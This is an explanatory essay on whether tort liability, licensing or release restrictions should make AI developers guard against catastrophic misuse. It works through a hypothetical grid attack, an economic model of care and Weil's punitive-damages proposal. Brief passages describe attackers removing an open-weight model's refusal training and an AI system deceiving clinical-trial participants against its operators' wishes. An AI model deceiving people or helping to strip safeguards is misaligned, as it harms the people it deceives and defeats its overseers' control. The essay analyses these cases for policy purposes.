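# Holding AI developers liable for catastrophic misuse, compared with licensing and release restrictions

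## Two ways to make AI developers careful

General-purpose AI models can write software, explain scientific methods and carry out long tasks on a computer, and criminals can use these abilities too. Legislators and courts have two main ways to make a developer (the company or research group that trains a model and decides how to release it) careful about that danger. They can set conditions the developer must meet before release, or make the developer pay after someone has used the model to do harm.

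In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a powerful model, runs every test and files every report that the law requires at the time, then posts the model online for anyone to download. Eight months later, a small group downloads it, removes the training that made it refuse dangerous requests, and uses it to break into an electricity company's control systems. The group shuts down a large city's grid for five days in winter. Patients die when hospital generators run out of fuel, pipes burst in unheated homes, factories shut down, and losses exceed a billion dollars. In debates over AI law, "catastrophic harm" roughly means mass casualties or damage of about half a billion dollars or more, though each law sets its own threshold.

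Before the release, a legislature could have required the developer to get a licence from a regulator, demanded harder tests, or barred the developer from posting the model for download while still letting it sell access. These are ex ante controls, legal conditions that apply before harm occurs. Regulators can back them with fines for breaking the rules, even if no one has been harmed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) counts such fines as a separate tool. But the developer in the hypothetical broke no rule, so the regulator cannot punish it and can only write stricter rules for the next model.

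The law can still impose liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. This duty comes mostly from tort law, the body of rules about injuries that people wrongfully cause one another. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of the US Congress, lists three purposes of tort law: to compensate the injured, to punish wrongdoers, and to deter people from acting in ways that may cause harm. Deterrence makes liability an alternative to licensing, because a developer that expects to pay damages for a blackout has a reason to prevent one.

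In the United States, tort law is mainly state law that judges have built up case by case, and it applies to new technologies without new legislation. It is unusually important for AI because American ex ante regulation of model development is "anemic", according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require safety frameworks and incident reports from developers of the most capable models, but in 2026 politicians in Washington were still disputing what a federal law should add or override. The European Union regulates more heavily, through its AI Act.

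### Who stands between the model and the victim

Several parties may stand between the people who train a model and the people it helps to injure. A deployer is a business that builds the model into its own product. A user gives the model its instructions. Downstream misuse is the harmful use of a released model by someone other than its developer. The victim has often had no dealings with the developer, deployer, or user, a point Weil (2025) emphasizes in *The case for AI liability*. Dissatisfied customers can take their business elsewhere, but the residents of a blacked-out city were never customers, so the developer loses no sales by neglecting their safety.

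The attackers are the obvious people to sue because they committed crimes and meant to do damage, but they are unlikely to have a billion dollars and may live in a country that will not extradite them. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the damages a court would award "judgment-proof". In the hypothetical, the group ran the model on its own machines, so there is no deployer to sue, and the victims' lawyers turn to the developer.

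There is an economic argument for holding developers liable when others misuse their models. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of liability, considers cases in which the person who directly causes harm has few assets but a second party has some control over that person's conduct. For example, an employer can refuse to let an untrained worker move hazardous waste. If the employer is also liable for the harm, it has a financial reason to insist on training. The argument is weaker when the second party has less control, and a developer's control over its users depends heavily on how it released the model.

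### What a victim must prove

Suppose one of the victims, a man whose breathing machine failed at home, survives with brain damage and sues. His ordinary claim is negligence, which requires him to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a motorist who causes a fatal crash by looking at a phone instead of the road. A motorist who hit someone despite driving carefully would normally not be liable for negligence.

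The plaintiff has to establish four things.

- **Duty.** The defendant owed him a duty of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that the general duty to avoid causing physical harm or property damage extends to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk, so he needs no contract with the developer.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that duty, for example by releasing the model without a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken.
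- **Causation.** He would have escaped injury but for the breach (but-for causation), and the link between breach and injury is not too remote for the law to recognise (proximate cause). A stranger's crime in the middle of the story makes the second test harder to meet.
- **Damage.** He suffered a kind of loss for which the law gives a remedy.

The last requirement would exclude much of the cost of a blackout from liability. Courts readily hear negligence claims over personal injury and damaged property, but are less willing to hear claims for purely economic loss, such as lost revenue. The man with the breathing machine and the owner of the burst pipes both have recognised injuries, but a café that only lost five days' takings may well recover nothing.

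If the plaintiff wins, the court awards compensatory damages, which are meant to put him back where he was before the harm, as far as money can. If the defendant's conduct was especially bad, the court may add punitive damages, a sum beyond the plaintiff's loss that serves to punish or deter.

Strict liability applies even if the defendant took reasonable care, so the victim doesn't have to prove breach. Weil (2024), in *Your AI Breaks It?*, illustrates it with dynamite. If rubble from a blast hits a bystander, whoever set off the charge must pay, however carefully they prepared. The bystander must still prove causation and damage. Courts apply this rule to only a short list of activities, and Shavell describes negligence as the dominant form of liability. Weil wants courts to add creating the most advanced AI systems to that list. Ramakrishnan argues against this, partly because developers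 would then hold back models whose benefits go largely to other people. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Some states may also come to treat models as products, which would make developers subject to a separate set of rules, some of which impose strict liability.

A developer that met every rule could win or lose depending on whether the court applies negligence or strict liability. Compliance is no defence under strict liability, but under negligence it is evidence of reasonable care. By default that evidence is not conclusive, and lawyers disagree about how much further a court would look. Weil expects the inquiry to be narrow. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects a court to ask, similarly,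 whether the developer ran the standard tests, not whether it should have released such a model at all. Van der Merwe and colleagues see more room for the plaintiff to win, because a company that meets the regulations but ignores a safety practice common among its competitors may still lose. The disagreement remains unresolved because courts have only begun to hear suits against the developers of general-purpose models, and the early ones largely concern chatbots and users' suicides.

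### Models that a developer can withdraw and models that it cannot

A model consists of many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. A developer can keep the weights on computers it controls and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface. It can then watch for suspicious requests, check who its users are, fix faults that appear after release, and cut off anyone it distrusts. If the developer in the hypothetical had done this, it might have noticed a new customer probing an electricity company's software and closed the account.

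It might also have missed the signs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported in its November update that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Ramakrishnan calls the protections on hosted models decidedly imperfect but still substantial.

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of a model with open weights. A person with modest technical skill can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot see this happen or recall the copies. The developer also cannot be sure at release what the model can do, since people sometimes find better ways of drawing out its abilities later. But open weights also let outside researchers examine how the model works internally, which they generally cannot do through a hosted service, and wide availability may reduce a few large companies' control over the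 technology.

Some developers restrict access to a model at first and widen it later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave one powerful recent model to selected organisations, including some responsible for critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. The electricity company in the hypothetical could have used such early access to repair its systems.

In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* put the lag between hosted and open-weight models at less than a year. The 2026 edition found misuse of open-weight models particularly hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026). If that lag holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a hosted model will be available for download within about a year, unless developers withhold it or the law stops them from releasing it.

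The form of release also affects when the law can make a developer more careful. The developer of a hosted model can keep taking precautions while the service runs, so rules and the fear of lawsuits can keep influencing it. A developer that releases open weights has to take almost all its precautions before publication.

### Liability, controls or both

People who prefer liability point out that experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, and a legislature that writes rules in advance has to settle on some view of the risk. Weil argues that damages don't require such agreement, because they depend on the harm that actually occurs. He adds that developers know their own models better than regulators do, and that a company has little reason to do more than a rule requires unless it will have to pay when the rule proves inadequate. The grid case fits that argument well, because the required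 tests were too weak and the developer was better placed than anyone to know it. When Anthropic objected in 2024 to SB 1047, a California bill on advanced models, it also asked for deterrence instead of enforcement before harm occurs, though it wanted narrower liability than Weil does.

Others would give developers rules to follow and protect them from lawsuits in return. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies under government supervision certify developers who opt in, and that certified developers be protected from tort liability for their customers' misuse. One reason to prefer rules to lawsuits is that judges and juries may lack the expertise to decide what careful AI development looks like, and they rule only after the damage is done.

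The case for combining liability with regulation goes back to work on accident law in the 1980s. Shavell (1983), *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors in choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run. These factors conflict for catastrophic misuse, because the developer's superior knowledge favours liability while the size of the harm and the difficulty of tracing it favour regulation. The same conflict arises in the formal model in Shavell (1984), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, where the regulator knows too little and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. The model shows that using both methods is generally better than using either alone.

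Van der Merwe and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI and say they would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence law at length, also concludes that it is not enough on its own, partly because fear of lawsuits can discourage a developer from investigating its model's dangers or disclosing what it finds.

### From the harm back to the release

Liability deters through a sequence of harm, suit, proof, judgment and payment, which can fail at any step. After the blackout, investigators may never learn that the attackers used an AI model, or which one, in which case nobody will sue the developer. If the victims do sue, they may fail to prove breach or causation. Most viable tort claims settle before judgment, and the rest can take years, sometimes decades. Plaintiffs who win can collect only what the developer and any insurer have. Weil points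 out that once the damages are large enough to bankrupt the company, a worse disaster costs it nothing more.

Liability makes people safer only if it affects the developer's earlier decisions about what to test, which safeguards to build, and whether to publish the weights. When making those decisions, the developer can only estimate what it might later have to pay, and each uncertain step between the harm and the payment lowers that estimate. The estimate also depends on how dangerous the developer thinks its model is. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most willing to release may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a company that sincerely believes its model is harmless will not expect to be sued over it.

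## How the threat of damages changes a release decision

When deciding whether to release a model, a developer weighs the damages it estimates it may have to pay against the cost of safeguards that would make that payment less likely. Economists have written this trade-off as a formula since at least the early 1980s. Putting numbers into the formula shows how a developer that knows the exact risk and acts rationally can still skip a precaution that everyone else would want it to take.

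### What society counts and what the developer counts

Let x be what a developer spends on care in a year, p the probability that someone uses its model to cause a catastrophe that year, and L the loss if that happens. Care means anything that lowers p at a price. Testing and monitoring count, but so does a six-month delay, or the income a company gives up by keeping its weights private. Society does best when the developer chooses the level of care that minimises

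x + pL.

More care costs more but reduces expected harm, so extra precautions are worthwhile as long as each additional dollar spent on them reduces that harm by more than a dollar.

The developer adds up something else. It pays damages only if the harm ends in a paid judgment, which happens with some probability q, and it cannot pay more than it has, which is A. It therefore minimises

x + p · q · min(L, A),

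where min(L, A) means whichever of the two is smaller. Apart from the letters, this is the expression that Shavell used in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. It assumes strict liability, so the developer owes damages however careful it was. If q is 1 and A is at least as large as L, the two totals are identical, and a purely selfish developer takes exactly the care that society wants. Otherwise it undercounts the harm.

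Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and that safeguards costing $30 million a year would cut the chance to 1 in 5,000. Expected harm is then $100 million a year without the safeguards and $20 million with them. Adding the cost of the safeguards brings the second figure to $50 million, which is still lower, so society should want them. Whether the developer chooses them depends on its own position.

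| Developer's position | Yearly cost without safeguards | Yearly cost with safeguards | Buys them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment certain, can pay in full | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Judgment certain, has $20 billion | $20 million | $34 million | No |
| One chance in four of a judgment, can pay in full | $25 million | $35 million | No |
| One chance in two of a judgment, has $60 billion | $30 million | $36 million | No |

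The safeguards cost $30 million and lower the yearly probability by 0.0008, so they pay for themselves once the developer's exposure, q · min(L, A), reaches $30 million divided by 0.0008, or $37.5 billion. The developer in the last row has an exposure of only $30 billion, because a judgment against it is uncertain and it could not pay the damages in full. If only one of these were true, it would buy the safeguards.

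Developers choose among many precautions, and each becomes worth buying at a different level of exposure. A filter that achieved the same reduction for $5 million a year would be worth buying at an exposure of only $6.25 billion, so the developer with $20 billion would install it. Weak liability can therefore lead a developer to keep cheap precautions and drop expensive ones. Keeping weights private may be the most expensive precaution for a company whose strategy depends on publishing them.

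The table also assumes that the developer knows p. If it wrongly believes that the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 and that the safeguards would remove four-fifths of it, it compares $32 million with $10 million and declines even if it is certain to pay in full.

The L that a court would award may also be too low. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil explains that in almost every US state nobody can sue for the value a dead person's life had to that person. The estate can claim for losses before death, such as hospital bills, and close relatives can claim for their own losses. US regulators, by contrast, value a life at around $10 million when they weigh the benefits of a safety rule. If a catastrophe killed many people quickly, a developer would therefore owe less in damages than the value regulators would put on those deaths.

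### When the harm is bigger than the company

Even large firms can be judgment-proof if the harm is big enough. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) distinguishes two effects of limited assets. Firms take too little care, as the table illustrates, and they engage in too much of the risky activity itself. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

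For an AI developer, the activity is releasing a model. Suppose that releasing it in its riskier form would earn the developer an extra $40 million a year. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would not release it, because it would expect to pay at least $50 million a year even with the safeguards. A developer that could pay only $20 billion would release it without safeguards, expecting to pay $20 million a year and keep the other $20 million. That release would cause $100 million a year in expected harm for a gain of $40 million.

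In that example, the developer receives all the gains. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability applies when the gains go largely to other people, as they often do when a developer publishes a model's weights. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that governments can reward such benefits directly through grants, tax credits or prizes. On this view, letting developers impose risks on strangers is a poorly targeted way to subsidize those benefits.

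A is also smaller than a company's total assets. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* explains that injured people are unsecured creditors, who collect only after lenders with a claim on particular property. If a developer has $20 billion of data centres and has pledged $15 billion of them to lenders, its victims can collect from only about $5 billion. The same article cites Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, which went bankrupt facing at least $40 trillion of potential tort liabilities. Courts may also award less than a company could pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair or socially undesirable.

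Under a negligence rule, if a court would accept the $30 million safeguards as reasonable care, buying them removes all of the developer's expected liability, compared with four-fifths under strict liability. The developer therefore buys them once it has $30 billion to lose, rather than $37.5 billion. Shavell proves more generally that limited assets reduce care less under negligence than under strict liability, because taking care brings a larger reward.

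Negligence works less well for the decision whether to release at all. A developer that has adopted the safeguards can ignore the remaining $20 million a year of expected harm, so it will release to earn an extra $40 million even though care and harm together cost society $50 million. Negligence's advantage in encouraging care also shrinks if, as Weil expects, courts ask only whether developers followed standard practices, because developers then have little reason to invent better ones.

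Shavell reviews several remedies for the judgment-proof problem, all with drawbacks. A legislature could require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may exclude parties who ought to take part. Here, a $100 billion requirement would exclude a developer with $20 billion, even though it could easily afford the $50 million a year that a careful release costs society.

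The legislature could instead require insurance. Few companies in this position would buy full cover voluntarily. Without safeguards, a fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $100 million a year, and $80 million of that would pay for losses the developer would never bear itself. Compulsory cover makes the developer pay for the whole expected harm through its premium, and an insurer that can see the developer's safeguards will charge it less for having them. If the insurer cannot see them, compulsory cover makes matters worse, because a fully insured developer no longer fears losing even its own assets.

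Courts or legislatures could also extend liability to others with money and some control over the developer, such as a parent company. Criminal penalties can deter managers whose company has little to lose, but imprisonment is costly for society. A regulator can also order the developer to install the safeguards, which ensures enough care if the regulator knows what to order. But the order doesn't make the developer pay for the harm that remains, so the developer may still release too readily.

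### Shavell's four tests

The formula includes two of the four tests in Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*. The developer's ability to pay is A, and the chance of escaping a suit lowers q. The formula does not include the other two tests, knowledge of the risk and administrative cost.

In one of his examples, a man cuts down a tree in his garden and it falls on his neighbour's garage. The tests favour liability here because the man knows more about the tree than any agency could, it is clear who did the damage, and he can probably pay for it. They favour regulation in others, provided that the regulator knows enough to write a sensible rule. A hotel fire or a collapsed dam can cost more than its owner has, someone with lung cancer may never learn whether the cause was a workplace, medical X-rays or neither, and some harms are spread so thinly that no single victim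 finds a suit worthwhile.

The strongest argument for using liability against catastrophic misuse rests on whether developers or regulators know more about the risk. In the AXRP interview, Weil says that even the leading companies don't know how to build reliably safe systems, and that he doubts Congress or an agency will work it out for them. But the danger of misuse also depends on who wants to attack, with what resources and against which targets, and a government's intelligence services may know more about that than any developer.

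Liability also seems cheaper to administer than regulation, although insurance complicates the comparison. Courts act only after harm happens, while a regulator must check every developer, including those that would never have caused harm. If developers took enough care to prevent all catastrophes, liability would cost nothing to run. But Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that broad strict liability would duplicate injury insurance that people already have, and that the extra insurance cost could outweigh the added safety for the people liability is meant to protect.

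Even a developer that understands its model perfectly will decline the safeguards if its exposure to damages is low enough, for example $5 billion.

### How damages and rules work together

Shavell's formal model shows how weak liability has to become before it stops helping. In the model, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range, so it has to set one standard for all firms. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. That suits a firm of average danger, but it is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones.

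Liability can correct some of this. If every firm has $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of being sued after an accident, the best standard falls to $70. That standard binds only the safest firms, because the threat of damages leads the others to spend more than $70 anyway. If firms have $60,000 in assets and a 50 per cent chance of being sued, the threat is too weak to push any of them past the standard, so adding liability achieves nothing and the best standard is again $86.12.

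In that last case, a firm's largest possible exposure is half of $60,000, or 30 per cent of the largest harm in the model. A developer with $20 billion and a one-in-four chance of a judgment over a $100 billion catastrophe has an exposure of 5 per cent of the harm. The percentages don't carry over exactly, because the result depends on how quickly spending on care reduces the risk, but the comparison suggests that prevention of the largest harms would have to rely mostly on rules. For misuse that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, the same developer can pay in full, and liability can add a good deal to a minimum standard.

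Shavell also extends the model to cases where the regulator knows something about the risk that the firms don't. If firms greatly underestimate the danger, regulation alone can again be best.

*Litigating Catastrophe*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that lawsuits can increase catastrophic risk. According to the article, they help when no regulatory scheme covers the risk, the defendant is creating it, and the suit addresses the underlying cause. Under the opposite conditions, for instance when the defendant is trying to reduce the risk, lawsuits may increase it.

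### Weil's remedy: punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants to change liability so that it can reach the largest harms. His proposal adapts Polinsky and Shavell's older argument, which he and his host discuss in the AXRP interview, that punitive damages should make up for the injurers who escape liability. If only one harm in four leads to a judgment, the court should award four times the loss. A developer with $20 billion could pay that award for a $1 billion harm, but for a $100 billion harm it could not pay even the basic award.

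In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts collect damages for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, in cases where the developer can still pay. When a model causes a modest harm in a way that shows it could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would make the developer pay for having risked that catastrophe. Weil calls this "pulling forward" the expected liability.

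He gives the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive award to a particular plaintiff, S, is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the total expected harm from the defendant's conduct that no court could practically make it pay for. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected harm that courts can make the defendant pay for, so CP / CT is the plaintiff's share. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average of EP across all the harms that courts can compensate. Dividing EP by EA puts more of the punitive damages on injuries that share a cause with the catastrophe.

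Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. The system acts against its operators' wishes, but the arithmetic is the same for misuse. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive a hundredth of that, $20 million, in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

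Without safeguards, the developer with $20 billion creates $100 million a year of expected harm from the catastrophe but expects to pay only $20 million, so its calculation leaves out $80 million a year. If the same weak safeguards also let criminals extort a hospital group one year in ten, causing $10 million of harm each time, the expected compensable harm from extortion is $1 million a year. With N at $80 million, CP at $10 million, CT at $1 million and EP equal to EA, the formula gives punitive damages of $800 million per incident. One such award every ten years on average adds the missing $80 million a year to the developer's expected costs.

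It also restores the right decision. If the safeguards make both the extortion and the catastrophe one-fifth as likely, expected punitive damages fall to $16 million a year. Ignoring the small sums for the hospital's own losses, the developer now faces the same totals as society, $50 million with the safeguards and $100 million without them, so it buys the safeguards.

The result depends on treating CT as an expectation from before the incident. Weil suggests that CT will be fairly easy to estimate, because the company will probably withdraw the model after it fails, so the jury need only ask how much compensable harm the model has done. In this example, that shortcut would wrongly set CT at $10 million instead of $1 million and reduce the award to $80 million. Paid once in ten years, that award would restore only a tenth of the missing cost.

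### An award eighty times the loss

Punitive damages of $800 million for a $10 million loss are a ratio of 80 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy constitutional due process. The Court set no rigid limit and left room for higher ratios where especially bad conduct causes a small economic loss. The Court also considers potential harm to the plaintiff, but most victims of the catastrophe in Weil's calculation would be other people.

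A court that limited the ratio to 9 to 1 would award $90 million for the extortion. The developer's yearly total would then be $29 million without the safeguards and about $36 million with them, so it still wouldn't buy them. An award of about $175 million, rather than $800 million, would be enough to change that decision. But that would be a ratio of 17.5 to 1, well above 9 to 1, and the developer would still undercount the harm when deciding whether to release at all.

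Existing doctrine is another obstacle, because a plaintiff who wants punitive damages must usually prove malice or recklessness, which Weil describes as roughly a very bad form of negligence. His proposal drops that requirement because even a careful developer can create an uninsurable risk. He argues that the change fits the main purpose of punitive damages, to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter enough. Many lawyers see another purpose, to express society's disapproval, and on that view it makes little sense to punish a company that did nothing blameworthy.

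Weil does not expect judges to make the change. He points out in the AXRP interview that they didn't adopt Polinsky and Shavell's proposal, which was simpler than his and came from more highly regarded scholars. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement, and Weil thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional problem by giving companies fair notice of what they could owe. But notice alone would not answer the Court's objection to high ratios. In February 2026 he was still presenting punitive damages for uninsurable risks, together with strict liability and compulsory insurance, in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026).

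### Too few near misses, or too much noise

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises the due process problem and adds practical ones. Suitable smaller cases may be hard to find. Courts would have to estimate how closely each case was related to a catastrophe, and under so much uncertainty their estimates would be improvised and vary widely. The signal to developers might end up so indirect that they would rather invest in good lawyers than in safety.

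Weil answers the point about estimates by noting that regulators also have to judge, at least implicitly, how large a risk is before deciding how strict to be. A jury would judge the risk of one particular model after seeing how it failed. He adds that juries needn't be accurate in every case. Developers respond to the average award they expect, so errors matter little unless awards are consistently too high or too low.

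The argument that juries will know more is weaker than it seems, because Weil also says that N must reflect what a reasonable person would have thought when the developer made its decision, and that evaluators should not change their estimates because an incident later happened. The failure can show them which routes to catastrophe to examine, but they must still estimate how likely each one looked beforehand. One advantage of ordinary damages is that the court only has to measure a harm that has occurred. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, another interview, Weil concedes that punitive damages for unrealised risks lose some of that advantage. An accurate average also doesn't answer Trout's point about lawyers, since a developer can lower its expected payments by winning cases as well as by preventing harm.

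Another worry, which Weil shares, is that developers would prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk. Suppose a cheap patch reduces the hospital extortions from one year in ten to one in a hundred but leaves the catastrophe just as likely. If the award stayed at $800 million, expected punitive damages would fall from $80 million a year to $8 million, and safeguards against the catastrophe would no longer be worth their cost to the developer.

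Weil's formula blocks this move by raising the award as incidents become rarer. CT falls to $100,000 a year while N stays at $80 million, so the award for each remaining incident rises to $8 billion and the expected cost is again $80 million. That works in theory, but the ratio is now 800 to 1. If the developer cut incidents to one year in a thousand, the award would rise to $80 billion, four times what the developer owns, and the judgment-proof problem would return in the cases that were supposed to solve it.

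A developer that settles quietly still pays for the larger risk, because a hospital group that could win $810 million at trial will not settle for $10 million. Weil has also considered sending part of any punitive award to a fund for AI safety. That would reduce what developers pay in settlements, because plaintiffs who keep only part of an award will accept less to drop the case.

Whether the threat of damages changes a release decision therefore depends on how common near misses are. Weil's rule of thumb, given in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, is that if the catastrophe is n times larger than the largest harm a developer and its insurers could pay for, near misses must be at least n times as likely as the catastrophe. If the harm would be $100 billion and the developer could pay $20 billion, near misses must be at least five times as likely. The hospital extortions are a hundred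 times as likely, so they easily meet this threshold. Weil notes that a lower frequency may be enough when the precautions are cheap.

Some near misses from misuse could lead to punitive damages. In one example from the interview, someone makes a pathogen with a model's help, and it sickens a few people but fails to spread. Weil would allow punitive damages there if the developer was liable, though he applies a more cautious test for liability to misuse than to a system that acts against its user's wishes. Other near misses would never reach a court. If police arrest attackers the day before they planned to shut down a power grid, nobody has suffered an injury to sue over. The smaller cases that do go to trial also face the difficulties that lower q. If only one extortion in four ended in a paid judgment, the $800 million award would have to be $3.2 billion.

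Trout would replace the punitive awards with a mandatory fee on large training runs. The government would set the fee from experts' estimates of the risk and, in return, cover uninsurable losses. This is in effect a tax on risk, and Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, sees a role for such a tax when injurers may escape suit, but only to fill the gap that liability leaves. Weil objects that AI risk has no uniform unit to tax. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two models of the same size can carry very different risks, so a tax based on size would charge careful and careless developers alike.

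Weil accepts that his scheme fails where near misses are rare, or where the risk is too large for any award to cover. For those cases he would create a regulator, mainly to set how much insurance each developer must carry. It could also ask a court to forbid a model's training or release if liability and insurance together were inadequate. He expects such a policy to be very difficult to pass politically.

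## When the law makes a developer answer for a user's crime

A developer needs to fear damages only if courts will make it pay for someone else's crime. American law has no single rule about this. The man whose breathing machine failed in the blackout could sue for negligence, for a defective product or for an abnormally dangerous activity, and judges treat the attackers' role differently under each claim. He could also try to show that the developer knowingly helped the attackers.

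### Carelessness about criminals

Judges once commonly treated a deliberate crime as a new cause that cleared anyone whose carelessness had made it possible. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend more favourable to victims, in which the crime excuses the defendant only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI developers would struggle to claim that they could not foresee misuse of their models, since many of them publish warnings about it. Ramakrishnan cites the Restatement of Torts, an unofficial summary of case law that American judges often follow. Under its rule, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who gives a stranger the key to someone's flat is not excused if the stranger burgles it.

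But a judge can also end the case by ruling that the defendant had no duty to guard against the crime. Car dealers can foresee that some buyers will drive dangerously, yet courts have ruled that dealers need not check whether customers have a licence. Judges rule this way when they think that lawsuits would damage ordinary trade too much. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is also flexible, and that a judge may call an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair.

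Courts are also more willing to impose a duty on people who create a danger than on people who fail to stop one. Publishing a model's weights creates a danger, while failing to notice that a customer is planning an attack looks more like failing to stop one, unless the service also helped plan it.

One precedent favours victims. Robert Stevens, a Florida man, died in 2001 after someone posted letters containing anthrax. His widow argued that the anthrax had come from a government laboratory with poor security. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court held that those who keep anthrax have a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Ramakrishnan thinks courts could reason the same way about a developer that lets someone steal a highly dangerous model. Other courts have been less receptive. North Carolina's Supreme Court said in 2013 that owning a lawful but dangerous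 object does not automatically make the owner liable when someone takes it and commits a crime.

The developer in the blackout case gave its model away, so it cannot argue that the model was stolen. But millions of people have lawful uses for a general-purpose model, whereas almost nobody has a lawful use for anthrax, so a judge could decide that the developer was more like a car dealer than like the laboratory.

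### The fertiliser cases

The closest precedents for catastrophic misuse favour the defendants. In 1995, bombers used ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, to destroy a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. Victims sued ICI Explosives, alleging that it had sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate as fertiliser. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998). It held that ICI had no duty to protect the victims from the bombers, and that the bombing was a superseding cause, which relieves earlier actors of liability.

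The victims pointed out that terrorists had used ammonium nitrate in bombs before. The court answered that so few people could find the right ingredients, mix them properly and set off the bomb that the manufacturer did not have to guard against those who could.

In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued companies whose fertiliser ingredients went into the bomb that killed six people there in 1993. It argued that additives could have made the ingredients harder to detonate. Another appeals court ruled for the companies, saying that the ingredients were not dangerous by themselves and that the companies had no reason to expect terrorists to turn them into a bomb.

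The argument from difficulty applies poorly to AI. A model's uplift, the extra ability it gives a criminal, may make a difficult crime possible for people who could not otherwise commit it. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, according to Ramakrishnan. A developer with such a test result cannot easily argue that too few people have the skill for the risk to matter.

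*Arcadian* gives developers a better argument. The attackers in the blackout case removed the model's refusals and presumably combined it with other tools, much as the bombers combined fertiliser with other materials. The victims would reply that the model already had the dangerous ability, and that everyone in the industry knows how easily users can remove the refusals from a model with published weights. They could also cite far more public warnings than the bombing victims could.

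Both courts ended their cases before they reached a jury, so neither had to decide whether the companies took reasonable care. If judges extend these rulings to AI, a developer's liability for a user's crime will not depend on the quality of its testing.

### Whether a model is a defective product

Under product liability, the victim could base a claim on the model instead of the developer's conduct. The victim would have to show that the model is a product, that the developer distributed it commercially, and that it was defective.

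American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was a product and let the case continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. The Oklahoma City bombing victims' claim failed that test because the ordinary buyer of fertiliser is a farmer, and the fertiliser was no more dangerous than farmers expected. The test would do little for blackout victims, because the model did what its users wanted and the victims were not users.

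Under the other test, courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits and usually consider whether a safer alternative was practicable. Victims might argue that the developer could have trained the model without certain material about industrial control systems. They would need evidence that this change would have reduced the danger without ruining the model for everyone else. In practice, proving this is close to proving negligence.

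Product liability also fits open weights poorly. Ramakrishnan explains that a company that publishes weights to gain a commercial advantage has arguably distributed a product commercially, but a developer with no commercial motive almost certainly has not. A charity and a company could therefore face different liability rules for publishing identical models, even though the danger to the public would be the same. Product liability also does not cover an unreleased model that someone steals from its developer.

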